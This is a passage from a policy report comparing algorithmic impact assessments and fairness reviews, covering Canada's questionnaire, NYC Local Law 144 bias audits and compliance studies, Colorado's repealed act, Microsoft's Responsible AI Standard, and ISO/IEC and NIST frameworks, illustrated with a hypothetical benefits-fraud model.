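A longer form would not satisfy critics who object to the idea of an impact itself. In 2021, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an impact is a construct institutions use to identify harms to people and act on them, not a fact that an assessor simply records. In their account, what counts as an impact depends on who does the assessing, what they know how to measure, and who has the power to demand changes.

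The benefits agency shows how this could work. Its assessor has to judge how long the effects of a payment stop last and whether they are reversible. The agency pays honest claimants in full after six weeks, so the assessor could describe the effect as a delayed payment and truthfully call it temporary and reversible. A claimant who lost a flat in the fifth week would describe the effect as the loss of a home, but only the assessor's description goes into the score.

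Metcalf and colleagues wanted impacts to stay as close as possible to the harms people experience, which they thought would require several kinds of expertise, including that of the affected communities. They did not conclude that assessments are useless or that all descriptions of impacts are equally good, but they worried that organisations would settle on measures that are easy for them to understand but too far from the harm. Canada's score seems open to this criticism because it combines the security classification of a database and the loss of somebody's income into one percentage. Some European methods avoid this by rating each right separately, without a total.

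Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, also from 2021, focuses more on the organisations doing the assessing, mainly private firms. Only the firm building a system knows enough to assess it properly, so a regulator has to leave it some discretion and rely on its good faith. But firms also want to make money and avoid liability, and will interpret the requirement accordingly. For example, a lawyer might reasonably advise an engineer not to write down a harm because the record could later appear in court.

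For this reason, Selbst doubted that compulsory assessments would soon make firms consider social harms early and reduce them. Selbst was more hopeful that regulators could learn from even imperfect assessments how firms build these systems and what the firms worry about, and that the habit of writing them could help change the industry's culture over time.

Even without a profit motive, a Canadian department that wants to process claims without paying someone to review each one has a good reason to prefer Level II to Level III, and its own staff fill in the form. They could lower the score without lying, because a question about how serious an effect is may have several defensible answers, and a team under pressure to launch can choose the mildest. The form's instructions say that teams should be ready to provide evidence on request, but this helps only if someone requests it.

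### Letting the public take part

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, tried to design a procedure that lets affected people help define the impacts. It wrote *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) for the National Health Service's AI Lab, which was planning a national collection of medical images, such as X-rays. Researchers and companies would apply to use the images to develop AI.

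Under the design, an applicant first lists the possible benefits and harms of its project. If the application passes an initial check, the applicant presents the project at a workshop where patients and members of the public discuss what it could do to people like them. The applicant then revises its assessment based on that discussion. A data access committee considers the assessment when deciding whether to give the applicant the images. The assessment is published, and the applicant revisits it as the project develops.

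This partly answers both criticisms. Patients can raise harms that developers would not have thought of, which is what Metcalf and colleagues wanted. In the benefits case, a dozen past claimants in a workshop would probably soon bring up rent. The applicant also has a reason to be thorough, because the committee might refuse it the data if the assessment is thin.

However, the design depends on a gatekeeper with something valuable to withhold, and a benefits agency that already has its claims data doesn't need anyone's permission to use them. A small group of patients also can't speak for every patient, and those with the least time or the worst health may be the least able to attend. The process is expensive too, because someone has to recruit participants, explain the technology, run the workshop and write up the results for every application.

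### The case for a fixed questionnaire

The best argument for Canada's approach is that it is inexpensive. A team can complete the form's 106 questions without hiring anyone. The directive covers everything from simple rules to machine learning, and a government that required a public workshop for every small sorting tool would probably end up with very few workshops or very few declared systems. The form is also public and openly licensed, so other governments can reuse it for free.

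A fixed form also makes assessments more consistent. The privacy professionals interviewed in 2025 had no common method, whereas Canada gives every department the same questions and a published rule for what follows from the answers. The benefits agency can't leave out the question about duration, even if it finds the question awkward. Because the weights are public, anyone can work out that 62 mitigation points would take a human out of the decision, and object, which would be much harder with a free-form report.

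This is a good reply, but asking every team the same questions doesn't ensure that they answer consistently. To find out whether they do, several teams would have to assess the same system and compare the levels they reached. Without that test, two systems at Level II might have similar effects, or one team might have answered more optimistically.

The questionnaire looks most useful for screening. With little effort, it can identify that a model that stops people's benefits deserves more attention than one that sorts forms by province, and it attaches duties to the result. It is much less useful for predicting a system's effects. Canada could keep the questionnaire and add something like the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop at Levels III and IV, where there should be fewer systems and more at stake. It would also need to stop the mitigation discount from moving systems out of those levels.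 Otherwise, the benefits agency could avoid the workshop by improving its audit trail.

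## From 2021: bias audits and what a fairness review measures

Canada's questionnaire covers many effects in little detail. New York City took nearly the opposite approach in 2021, when it passed a law requiring employers to measure whether their hiring software selects people of different sexes and races at different rates. Local Law 144 calls this measurement a "bias audit", which is a fairness review in the sense used here. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such an audit for commercial software.

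### What Local Law 144 requires

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to make predictions about candidates or sort them into classes, if the tools substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that screening counts, so the law can cover software that sorts CVs before anyone gets an interview. The law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

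The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially assists" narrowly, as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% could therefore fall outside the law, even though reversing those weights would bring it inside.

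An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. Auditors don't count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit was done.

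The employer then posts a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The employer also does not have to act on the results, and can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit as long as the figures are published. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figures could be used as evidence in cases under those laws.

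### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

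US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

The city's rule includes an invented audit of 2,571 applicants that shows how easily these ratios can change when a group is small. Women have a ratio of 0.979 compared with men, which looks fine. Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

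The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these 17 women. This is statistically reasonable because a ratio that one person can change so much isn't very informative, but it also means that the smallest groups can go without a result year after year.

### The ratio applied to benefit claims

Local Law 144 covers only employment decisions, so it would not apply to the hypothetical benefits agency's model. But the arithmetic in its bias audits works just as well on benefits claims.

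| | Group X | Group Y | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 | |
| Flagged | 1,600 (8%) | 3,400 (4.25%) | 4.25 / 8 = 0.53 |
| Not flagged | 18,400 (92%) | 76,600 (95.75%) | 92 / 95.75 = 0.96 |

In hiring, people want to be selected. For a claimant, the closest equivalent is not being flagged, and the ratio of the two groups' rates of not being flagged is 0.96, well above 0.8. But the model flags Group X's claims at nearly twice the rate of Group Y's, and dividing Group Y's flag rate by Group X's gives 0.53.

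Both figures are correct. They differ because flags are rare, so nearly everyone in both groups goes unflagged and the two unflagged percentages are similar. Group X's flag rate would have to rise from 8% to more than 23% before the first ratio fell below 0.8. An auditor could get a reassuring number just by choosing which outcome to count.

The flag rate is the better choice here because a flag stops payment. But the New York formula gives the group with the highest rate a ratio of 1, so Group X would get 1.00 and Group Y 0.53. A reader used to hiring audits would wrongly conclude that Group Y was worse off, when Group X is flagged more often.

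Neither ratio takes account of which claims were honest. Suppose 800 of Group X's 1,600 flagged claims were fraudulent, and 200 of Group Y's 3,400. The model would then have wrongly flagged 800 claims in Group X and 3,200 in Group Y, which is 4% of each group's claims. If the 1,000 frauds were split differently, honest members of Group X could be wrongly flagged much more often than those of Group Y. The ratio would be 0.53 in every case, so it is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show whether the model is unfair.

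The agency could also fix the ratio without helping many people. If it flagged 5% of each group, it would still flag 5,000 claims. If one in five of those was fraudulent, 4,000 honest claimants would still go six weeks without money. The impact ratio would also be perfect if the agency flagged 8% of Group Y as well, but it would then flag 8,000 claims and, at the same accuracy, leave 6,400 honest people unpaid.

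### What an audit finds that an impact assessment may not

A bias audit measures disparity, normally using records of how the tool treated real applicants. An assessor writing before launch doesn't have those records. The assessor can rate the risk to Group X as "medium", but people outside the agency can do little with that rating. A claimant's lawyer or a journalist can check a published figure of 0.53 and ask about it.

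The audit is this precise because it leaves out most of what an impact assessment covers. It doesn't examine what the tool is for or whether the employer needs it. Harm that falls equally on every group doesn't appear in the ratio, as the example of 6,400 unpaid claimants shows, and the audit doesn't cover how a person can appeal. It also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish a complete audit without checking how its tool treats older or disabled applicants. It deals only with the unequal allocation of opportunities, one of the three kinds of unfairness in Microsoft's guide.

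Even as a test of bias, the audit is incomplete. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter objected that the audit equates bias with differences between groups and ignores validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. This seems right, because a tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have excellent impact ratios but would be useless for hiring.

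A narrow rule can still be useful. A law that specifies which ratios to calculate leaves companies less room for vague answers than one that requires a discussion of impacts, and it lets outsiders compare results across companies. How much this helps in practice depends on whether employers publish the audits and whether the data in them is reliable.

### Whether employers comply

Wright and colleagues looked for the audits soon after enforcement began. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might spend. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York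 City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues explain why this 5% can't be read as a compliance rate. An employer without an audit might be breaking the law, but it might also have no such tool, or have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

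Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were withholding bad results. They cite interviews in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, in which auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit could be rational for an employer, because a fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on the employer's own figures could cost more.

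For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their collection was larger, with 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is less favorable than the earlier finding but compatible with it, because an audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

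Missing data was a worse problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to report how many such applicants there are, but excludes them from the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much missing demographic data could change these ratios. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives women a ratio of 0.83. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 200, or 25%, and their ratio would be 0.42. If the tool selected every one, the rate would be 75% and the ratio 1.25. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belong to the group being measured, which the researchers accept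 is unlikely, 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. Even when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones demographically, the share was 28%.

Some audits did not measure the tool's effects on real applicants. The rule allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One of these audits gave fake applicants scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The source of the data matters because employers set different cut-offs. The benefits agency has a similar problem, because a ratio calculated at the median score would be based on the top half of its claims, while the model flags only the top 5%.

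In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

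The comptroller counted 17 potential violations among 32 companies, which sounds like a high rate, and these companies had at least published something. The city had not fully investigated the potential violations. The count is also weak evidence about employers that published nothing, whose compliance is even less clear.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process to find violations that nobody had complained about. This leaves a large gap, because a rejected applicant usually cannot know that a tool was involved unless the employer sends the notice.

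The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a broader study and a public report on how these tools affect employees. This is closer in scope to an impact assessment, but the law requires a single study by the city rather than one from each employer.

### Colorado's "impact assessment"

The name of a review can be misleading. Colorado's act on high-risk AI, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required many deployers to complete an "impact assessment". Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that the assessment was annual and formed part of how a deployer would show that it had taken reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of protected characteristics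 such as race or age.

The assessment was wider than a New York bias audit because a deployer also had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, data and monitoring. But discrimination was the only risk the act required the deployer to analyse, so in this report's terms the assessment was a fairness review with some of the documentation of an impact assessment. If the benefits agency had followed the same template, it would have had to examine the difference between 8% and 4.25% closely. It could have left out the effects of six weeks without money, as long as they fell on both groups equally.

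None of this took effect. Colorado first postponed the act to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that repealed it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The replacement does not require impact assessments. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, which is due to take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

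Instead of completing the assessment, deployers will have to tell people about automated decisions, explain them, correct errors and consider requests for human review, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes. An honest claimant might well prefer this, because asking a person to look at the file could restart the payments, which a report on group disparities would not do. The drawback is that these rights mostly help one claimant at a time, after the agency has stopped the payment, and nobody has to consider beforehand whether stopping 5,000 payments is a good idea.

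### The data a fairness review needs

All of these calculations depend on knowing which group each person belongs to. The benefits agency can compare 8% with 4.25% only if its records show who is in Group X. If the groups are ethnic, a privacy reviewer would ask why the agency keeps a list of claimants' ethnicities and who else might see it.

Deleting the ethnicity column doesn't make the model fair. The model could still treat Group X differently through postcodes, work histories or anything else that differs between the groups, and the agency would have no way to tell. People's ethnicity can be guessed from their names or addresses, but the guesses can be wrong, and New York does not allow auditors to use inferred data. That rule protects the quality of the figures but leaves auditors with the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found.

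The conflict is greater in the European Union. The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an organisation can test for sex or age bias under the ordinary rules, but it needs a further justification to test for ethnic bias.

The AI Act of 2024 allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data for bias correction, in exceptional cases where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amendment of July 2026 extended the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then control who has access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias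 is corrected or the retention period ends.

The change could matter to the benefits agency if it bought its model from a software company. As the deployer, the agency holds the claims and knows their outcomes, so it can test the flags for bias better than the company can. It would still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR, and its DPIA would have to cover the fairness test as well as the model. The amendment doesn't give the agency any data it lacks. If it has never recorded ethnicity, it will have to ask claimants, and some may reasonably decline to tell an agency that is checking whether to stop their payments.

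## From 2022: impact assessments in corporate standards

Microsoft's rules for its own products require a team to complete an impact assessment before it builds anything. Most of the detailed work on fairness, safety and privacy comes later, under separate requirements. A bias audit in New York, by contrast, normally examines a tool that has already sorted real applicants, after its developer has made most of the important decisions about it.

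Microsoft (2022) published version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. The company explained that laws had not caught up with the risks of AI and that its product teams needed concrete guidance. Its 17 goals cover accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. The standard binds only Microsoft's teams, but other organisations can copy it, and a later international standard resembles it in places.

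### An assessment before development

Goal A1 applies to every AI system Microsoft makes. The team writes the assessment early, typically while defining what the product is for. Internal reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever an intended use is added, and before each new release stage, such as a move from a private trial to general sale.

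The early deadline gives the reviewers some power, because an objection at this point wastes a few weeks of planning, while one made two years later could mean scrapping a finished product. But the reviewers are approving a prediction about something nobody has built yet.

The updates are meant to fix this by requiring the team to reopen the assessment once it has test results. But a product about to launch has customers waiting and a sales team backing it, so the second review probably has less influence than the first, despite much better evidence.

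A1 has no screening step, so a team cannot avoid the assessment by answering no to one question, and even a spell-checker needs one.

### What the template asks

The template, which Microsoft (2022) released with the standard, has five parts:

1. **System information:** what the team is building and why, where and in which languages people will use it, when the team plans to release it, and its intended uses.
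2. **Intended uses:** for each use, how the system would solve the problem, who could benefit or be harmed, and which demographic groups need attention.
3. **Adverse impact:** restricted and unsupported uses, known limitations, and what failure or misuse would do to people.
4. **Data requirements:** what data the system needs, and whether existing data sets are suitable.
5. **Summary of impact:** every harm from the earlier parts, with a planned mitigation for each, followed by a sign-off.

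The second part also has four multiple-choice scales for how proven the technology is, how hard the task is, how much people oversee the system, and how unpredictable its surroundings are. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the template does not turn the answers into a score, so a team cannot lower its obligations by collecting points. It also has no published rule for what should happen after a bad set of answers.

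Microsoft's accompanying guide shows how a team might identify a system's intended uses, using its hospital example, a system that predicts how long patients will stay. The team lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and then sorts them. Allocating beds and scheduling nurses are intended uses. Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse. Refusing treatment because the system predicts a full ward is an "unsupported use", a foreseeable use that the team did not design or test the system for.

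The team then lists the people affected. It separates emergency patients from patients with scheduled surgery, because the model often has less medical history for emergency patients and staff are under more stress when they use its predictions. It leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records trained the model, on the grounds that the finished system cannot affect them. Microsoft took the structure of this exercise from Value Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology.

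The sign-off is weaker than the rest of the form. Each reviewer confirms that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise, and at minimum the product manager should check that it is complete. Nobody has to state that the remaining harm is acceptable. A reviewer could therefore truthfully sign the template for a terrible idea if several departments had discussed it thoroughly, although teams must still secure whatever approvals their part of the company requires.

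### Sensitive and Restricted Uses

Goal A2 sends the more serious cases to Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI. A team must report a "Sensitive Use" if the use or misuse of its system could:

- affect someone's legal status or rights, or their access to things like credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing or welfare benefits
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

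The office reviews the case and can add requirements. Because misuse counts, a team cannot avoid the review by saying it never intended the harmful use. In the hospital example, every use on the team's list is sensitive, including nurse scheduling.

"Restricted Uses" are uses that the office has specifically limited. The office changes the list from time to time, so teams have to consult it whenever they complete or review an assessment. All teams must also check their systems against both categories at least once a year.

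The benefits model would clearly be a Sensitive Use, since the first trigger names welfare benefits.

### How the goals divide the work

Most of the other goals use information from the assessment. The team records a concern in the template, and a separate goal specifies what to build, measure or publish in response.

| Goals | What the team records in the assessment | What it must do elsewhere |
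|---|---|---|
| A3: Fitness for purpose | How the system solves the problem in each intended use | Set performance targets, test against them, give customers the evidence |
| A4: Data | What data the system needs, and whether existing data is suitable | Evaluate every data set |
| A5: Human oversight | Who oversees the system, and their duties | Test whether they can do it in realistic conditions |
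| T1 to T3: Transparency | Who uses the outputs, who is subject to them, who decides to adopt the system | Make the outputs understandable, publish documentation, disclose the use of AI where relevant |
| F1 to F3: Fairness | Which demographic groups are at risk | Measure differences between groups and try to reduce them |
| RS1 to RS3: Reliability and safety | What predictable failures would do to people | Set operating ranges and error rates, plan for failures, monitor the system |
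| PS1 and PS2: Privacy and security | Whether the goals apply | Follow the company's privacy standard and security policy |
| I1: Inclusiveness | Whether the goal applies | Follow the company's accessibility standards |

This division is sensible because identifying who could be hurt and measuring how often it happens are different skills. A social worker might be much better than an engineer at identifying who could be hurt, but unable to do the measurement. But the guide also encourages teams to treat compliance with a goal as the mitigation for a harm. Teams therefore have a ready-made procedure for harms that match a goal, but have to work out their own response to any others.

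### The fraud model under Microsoft's standard

Suppose a company following the standard had developed the fraud model and sold it to the benefits agency. The company might define the intended use as "fraud investigators at a benefits agency use the model to choose which claims to investigate". This definition includes a user, a purpose and a setting, as the guide requires. It doesn't mention stopping payments, because that is the agency's policy.

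The whole assessment depends on this sentence. A developer that knows about the payment stop should list six weeks without income as a harm to honest claimants, while one that doesn't know might list the inconvenience of an investigation. A careful team could at least foresee that some agencies would stop payments, and declare that stopping them because of a flag alone is an unsupported use. The agency would then have a written warning, though it could ignore it.

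**Fairness.** F2 covers systems whose outputs directly affect the allocation of resources in areas such as social welfare. The developer names Group X in the assessment as a group at risk and sets a maximum difference between the rates at which the model flags each group's claims. The standard lets the developer choose the number and whether the difference is absolute or relative. The model flags 8% of Group X's claims and 4.25% of Group Y's, a gap of 3.75 percentage points, so it would pass a limit of five points. It would fail if one group's rate could be at most 1.25 times the other's, because Group X's rate is nearly 1.9 times Group Y's.

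Under F1, which covers quality of service, the developer states any minimum level of performance that every group should get, as well as the maximum gap between groups. A minimum can detect a problem that New York's impact ratio cannot. If the developer required at least half of the flagged claims in each group to be fraudulent, the model would fail however the frauds were distributed among the groups, because only one in five flagged claims overall is fraudulent.

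Failing either goal does not automatically block the release. The team must reassess the design, consult a lawyer about the trade-offs, document any factors that justify the remaining differences, and tell customers about them. This is honest towards the agency that buys the model, but the agency may still accept the differences because the model finds 1,000 frauds.

F3 covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups. It would apply if the model wrote a description of each claimant for the investigator, but not if it only produced a flag. F3 requires an evaluation but not numerical release criteria, and Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing this kind of harm are less advanced.

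**Reliability and safety.** RS1 requires the developer to define acceptable error rates and the conditions in which the model works reliably. For the fraud model, these conditions might include how complete the claim records are and how recently the benefit rules changed. The developer also has to choose which error rate to limit, because the model wrongly flags only 4% of all claims, but 80% of its flags are wrong. Under RS1, teams should consider whether some uses need lower rates of false positives. Fraud detection seems to be one of these uses, because a false positive can stop someone's income.

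Under RS2, the developer records in the assessment what a false flag would do to a claimant, then decides how to prevent it or what to fall back on when it happens. One fallback would be to keep paying the claimant until an investigator had read the file. For failures nobody predicted, the developer must plan how to roll the system back and document how long this would take.

A rollback would not undo all the damage. If a faulty update flagged 50,000 claims in one morning, the developer might restore the old model within an hour, but the payments would stay stopped until the agency restarted them. RS3 requires monitoring after release, including a way for the public to submit feedback, and the developer might first learn about the stopped payments from that feedback.

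**Privacy and security.** PS1 and PS2 are one sentence each and require the team to design the system to comply with Microsoft's privacy standard and security policy where those apply. This avoids duplicating procedures the company already had. *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's account of its internal AI projects, describes privacy and security as separate "trust domains" that work with the Office of Responsible AI.

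Because the reviews are separate, the team may have to resolve conflicts between them. F2 requires the developer to check whether its data includes the groups at risk and to collect more to fill any gaps. If Group X is an ethnic group, the developer faces the same conflict with privacy that a bias auditor does, and the standard does not explain how to resolve it.

### What has changed since 2022

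Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to the standard in 2023, and over the next two years it issued guidance on newer capabilities such as persistent memory. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" standard, but the company does not seem to have published the full text of this version, as it did for the 2022 one.

The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platforms and applications. Some requirements apply to everything in a category, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

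The deployer chapter is important because the 2022 standard mostly covered products Microsoft built. A team deploying another company's application must now examine the developer's documentation, assess the risks of its own use, and document the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. That record is closer to a risk acceptance than the 2022 sign-off was. Under a similar rule, the benefits agency would have to justify the six-week payment stop itself, whatever the developer had written about intended uses.

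Microsoft's current use of impact assessments is less clear. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) lists impact assessments among the ways the company identifies risks, along with threat modelling, customer feedback, incident response, outside research and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The 2026 transparency report has a very similar list but leaves out impact assessments and describes "risk assessment" requirements instead. The list may be incomplete, and the assessment's questions may have survived under another name. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offers the assessment guide and template to other organisations.

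The company has also become more sceptical of assessing a system only once. In the 2026 report, Microsoft argues that static assessments are less effective for AI agents, because the risks depend on which tools, data and permissions an agent has at a given moment. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) similarly argues that organisations need to monitor their systems and intervene after deployment, as well as assess them beforehand. This is reasonable, but monitoring works best for effects that appear in the system's logs, and an effect such as an eviction does not appear there.

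### What the reviews cover

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes pre-deployment checks on every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every model in its own Phi family. According to the 2026 report, the company reviewed more than 450 Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features (about ten per working day) from July 2025 to June 2026.

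To handle this volume, Microsoft has employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply. Canada similarly uses a questionnaire for screening. The process needs the quality checks Microsoft added, because a wrong answer at the start could result in less demanding requirements for a risky product.

More than 30% of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Custom work gives developers the best opportunity to assess actual effects, because they can ask the customer how it will use the outputs. A developer building the fraud model specifically for the benefits agency would have little excuse for not knowing about the payment stop.

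Two examples in the 2026 report give some idea of what a Sensitive Use review examines. One is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. The reviewers concentrated on attempts to trick the agent, harmful content, and accuracy. In response, Microsoft required users to approve actions that send or change content, unless they had already given permission. This is mostly what a safety reviewer would do. The agent also labels its work as AI-assisted for recipients and refuses to evaluate individual employees, which suggests a somewhat broader assessment. But the example does not discuss people whose job is to manage other people's calendars.

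The review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, focused more on how people would use the system. The team worried that users would leave out important details. For example, someone might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, and receive an answer that was correct but unsafe for them. A test of the model's medical knowledge alone could easily have missed this problem. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it.

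### Google's different kind of disclosure

Google has published less about its internal procedure, but more is public about the result of one assessment. In 2019 it hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the human rights effects of a tool that recognises celebrities in films and photographs. BSR published a summary of its assessment. Google restricted the tool to approved media and entertainment customers and gave celebrities a way to opt out.

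The assessment Google commissioned is useful because readers can compare the concerns it raised with the product Google released. Microsoft's blank template shows what its teams had to consider in 2022, but very little about what they concluded. However, Google's assessment covered only one product, and Google chose which assessment to commission.

Companies can also easily change their own limits. Google's 2018 AI principles publicly listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, but the company removed the list in February 2025. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI can likewise revise its Restricted Uses whenever it wants. Companies need to update such lists as technology changes, but people outside the company have no say in whether an update makes the list stricter or looser.

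### Risk and impact in ISO/IEC 42001

International standards bodies have turned this sort of company practice into requirements that an outside auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI published in December 2023, requires an AI risk assessment and a separate AI system impact assessment.

The risk assessment identifies what could help the organisation achieve its objectives for AI or prevent it from doing so. The organisation estimates the consequences and likelihood of each risk and decides which to treat first. The impact assessment determines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account where the organisation uses it.

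The benefits agency could get very different answers from a risk assessment and an impact assessment. If its objective is to reduce fraud without breaking the law, the main risks in its risk assessment might be a lawsuit, a backlog of 5,000 investigations, and fraudsters who learn to avoid detection by the model. The agency could rate the payment stop as a low risk if it is lawful and honest claimants eventually get their money. An impact assessment would start with the effect on a household that has no income for six weeks.

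The two assessments overlap. The risk assessment must also consider consequences for individuals and societies, and the organisation must take the results of the impact assessment into account when it assesses risk. A separate impact assessment is still worthwhile because it starts with claimants, which makes it harder to overlook them. Many of the privacy professionals interviewed in 2025 complained that assessments concentrated on risks to the organisation.

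The organisation must document the results and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. It does not have to publish anything. It can obtain a certificate from an outside auditor, and Microsoft has obtained certificates for several products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. A certificate means that an auditor found a working management system, though individual assessments within that system may still have reached poor conclusions.

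### The process in ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out the impact assessment. It is guidance, so organisations do not get certified for following it. An organisation first sets up a process that all its assessments will use:

1. It documents the process and connects it to existing ones, such as privacy assessments.
2. It decides when to assess a system, what each assessment will cover, and who is responsible.
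3. It sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts.
4. It carries out the assessment and analyses the results.
5. It records and reports them, and obtains approval.
6. It monitors the system and reviews the assessment when circumstances change.

The third step could make a real difference if the organisation takes it before it has a product to defend. If the benefits agency had decided in advance that losing a household's main income for more than two weeks was a severe impact, its assessor could not later have rated the six-week stop as minor by calling it a delayed payment. Deciding early makes it harder to change the definition of an impact to suit a launch, though it does not settle what counts as one.

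The assessment follows the usual steps and has much in common with Microsoft's template, including the terms "sensitive uses" and "restricted uses" and the questions about geography and language. The similarities suggest that corporate practice influenced the international standard. One advantage is that companies had already tried the questions, but a form designed for product teams may not suit a benefits agency as well.

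### Impacts in NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary. Its four functions are "Govern" (setting policies and responsibilities), "Map" (establishing the context and identifying risks), "Measure" (testing and tracking those risks) and "Manage" (deciding what to do about them).

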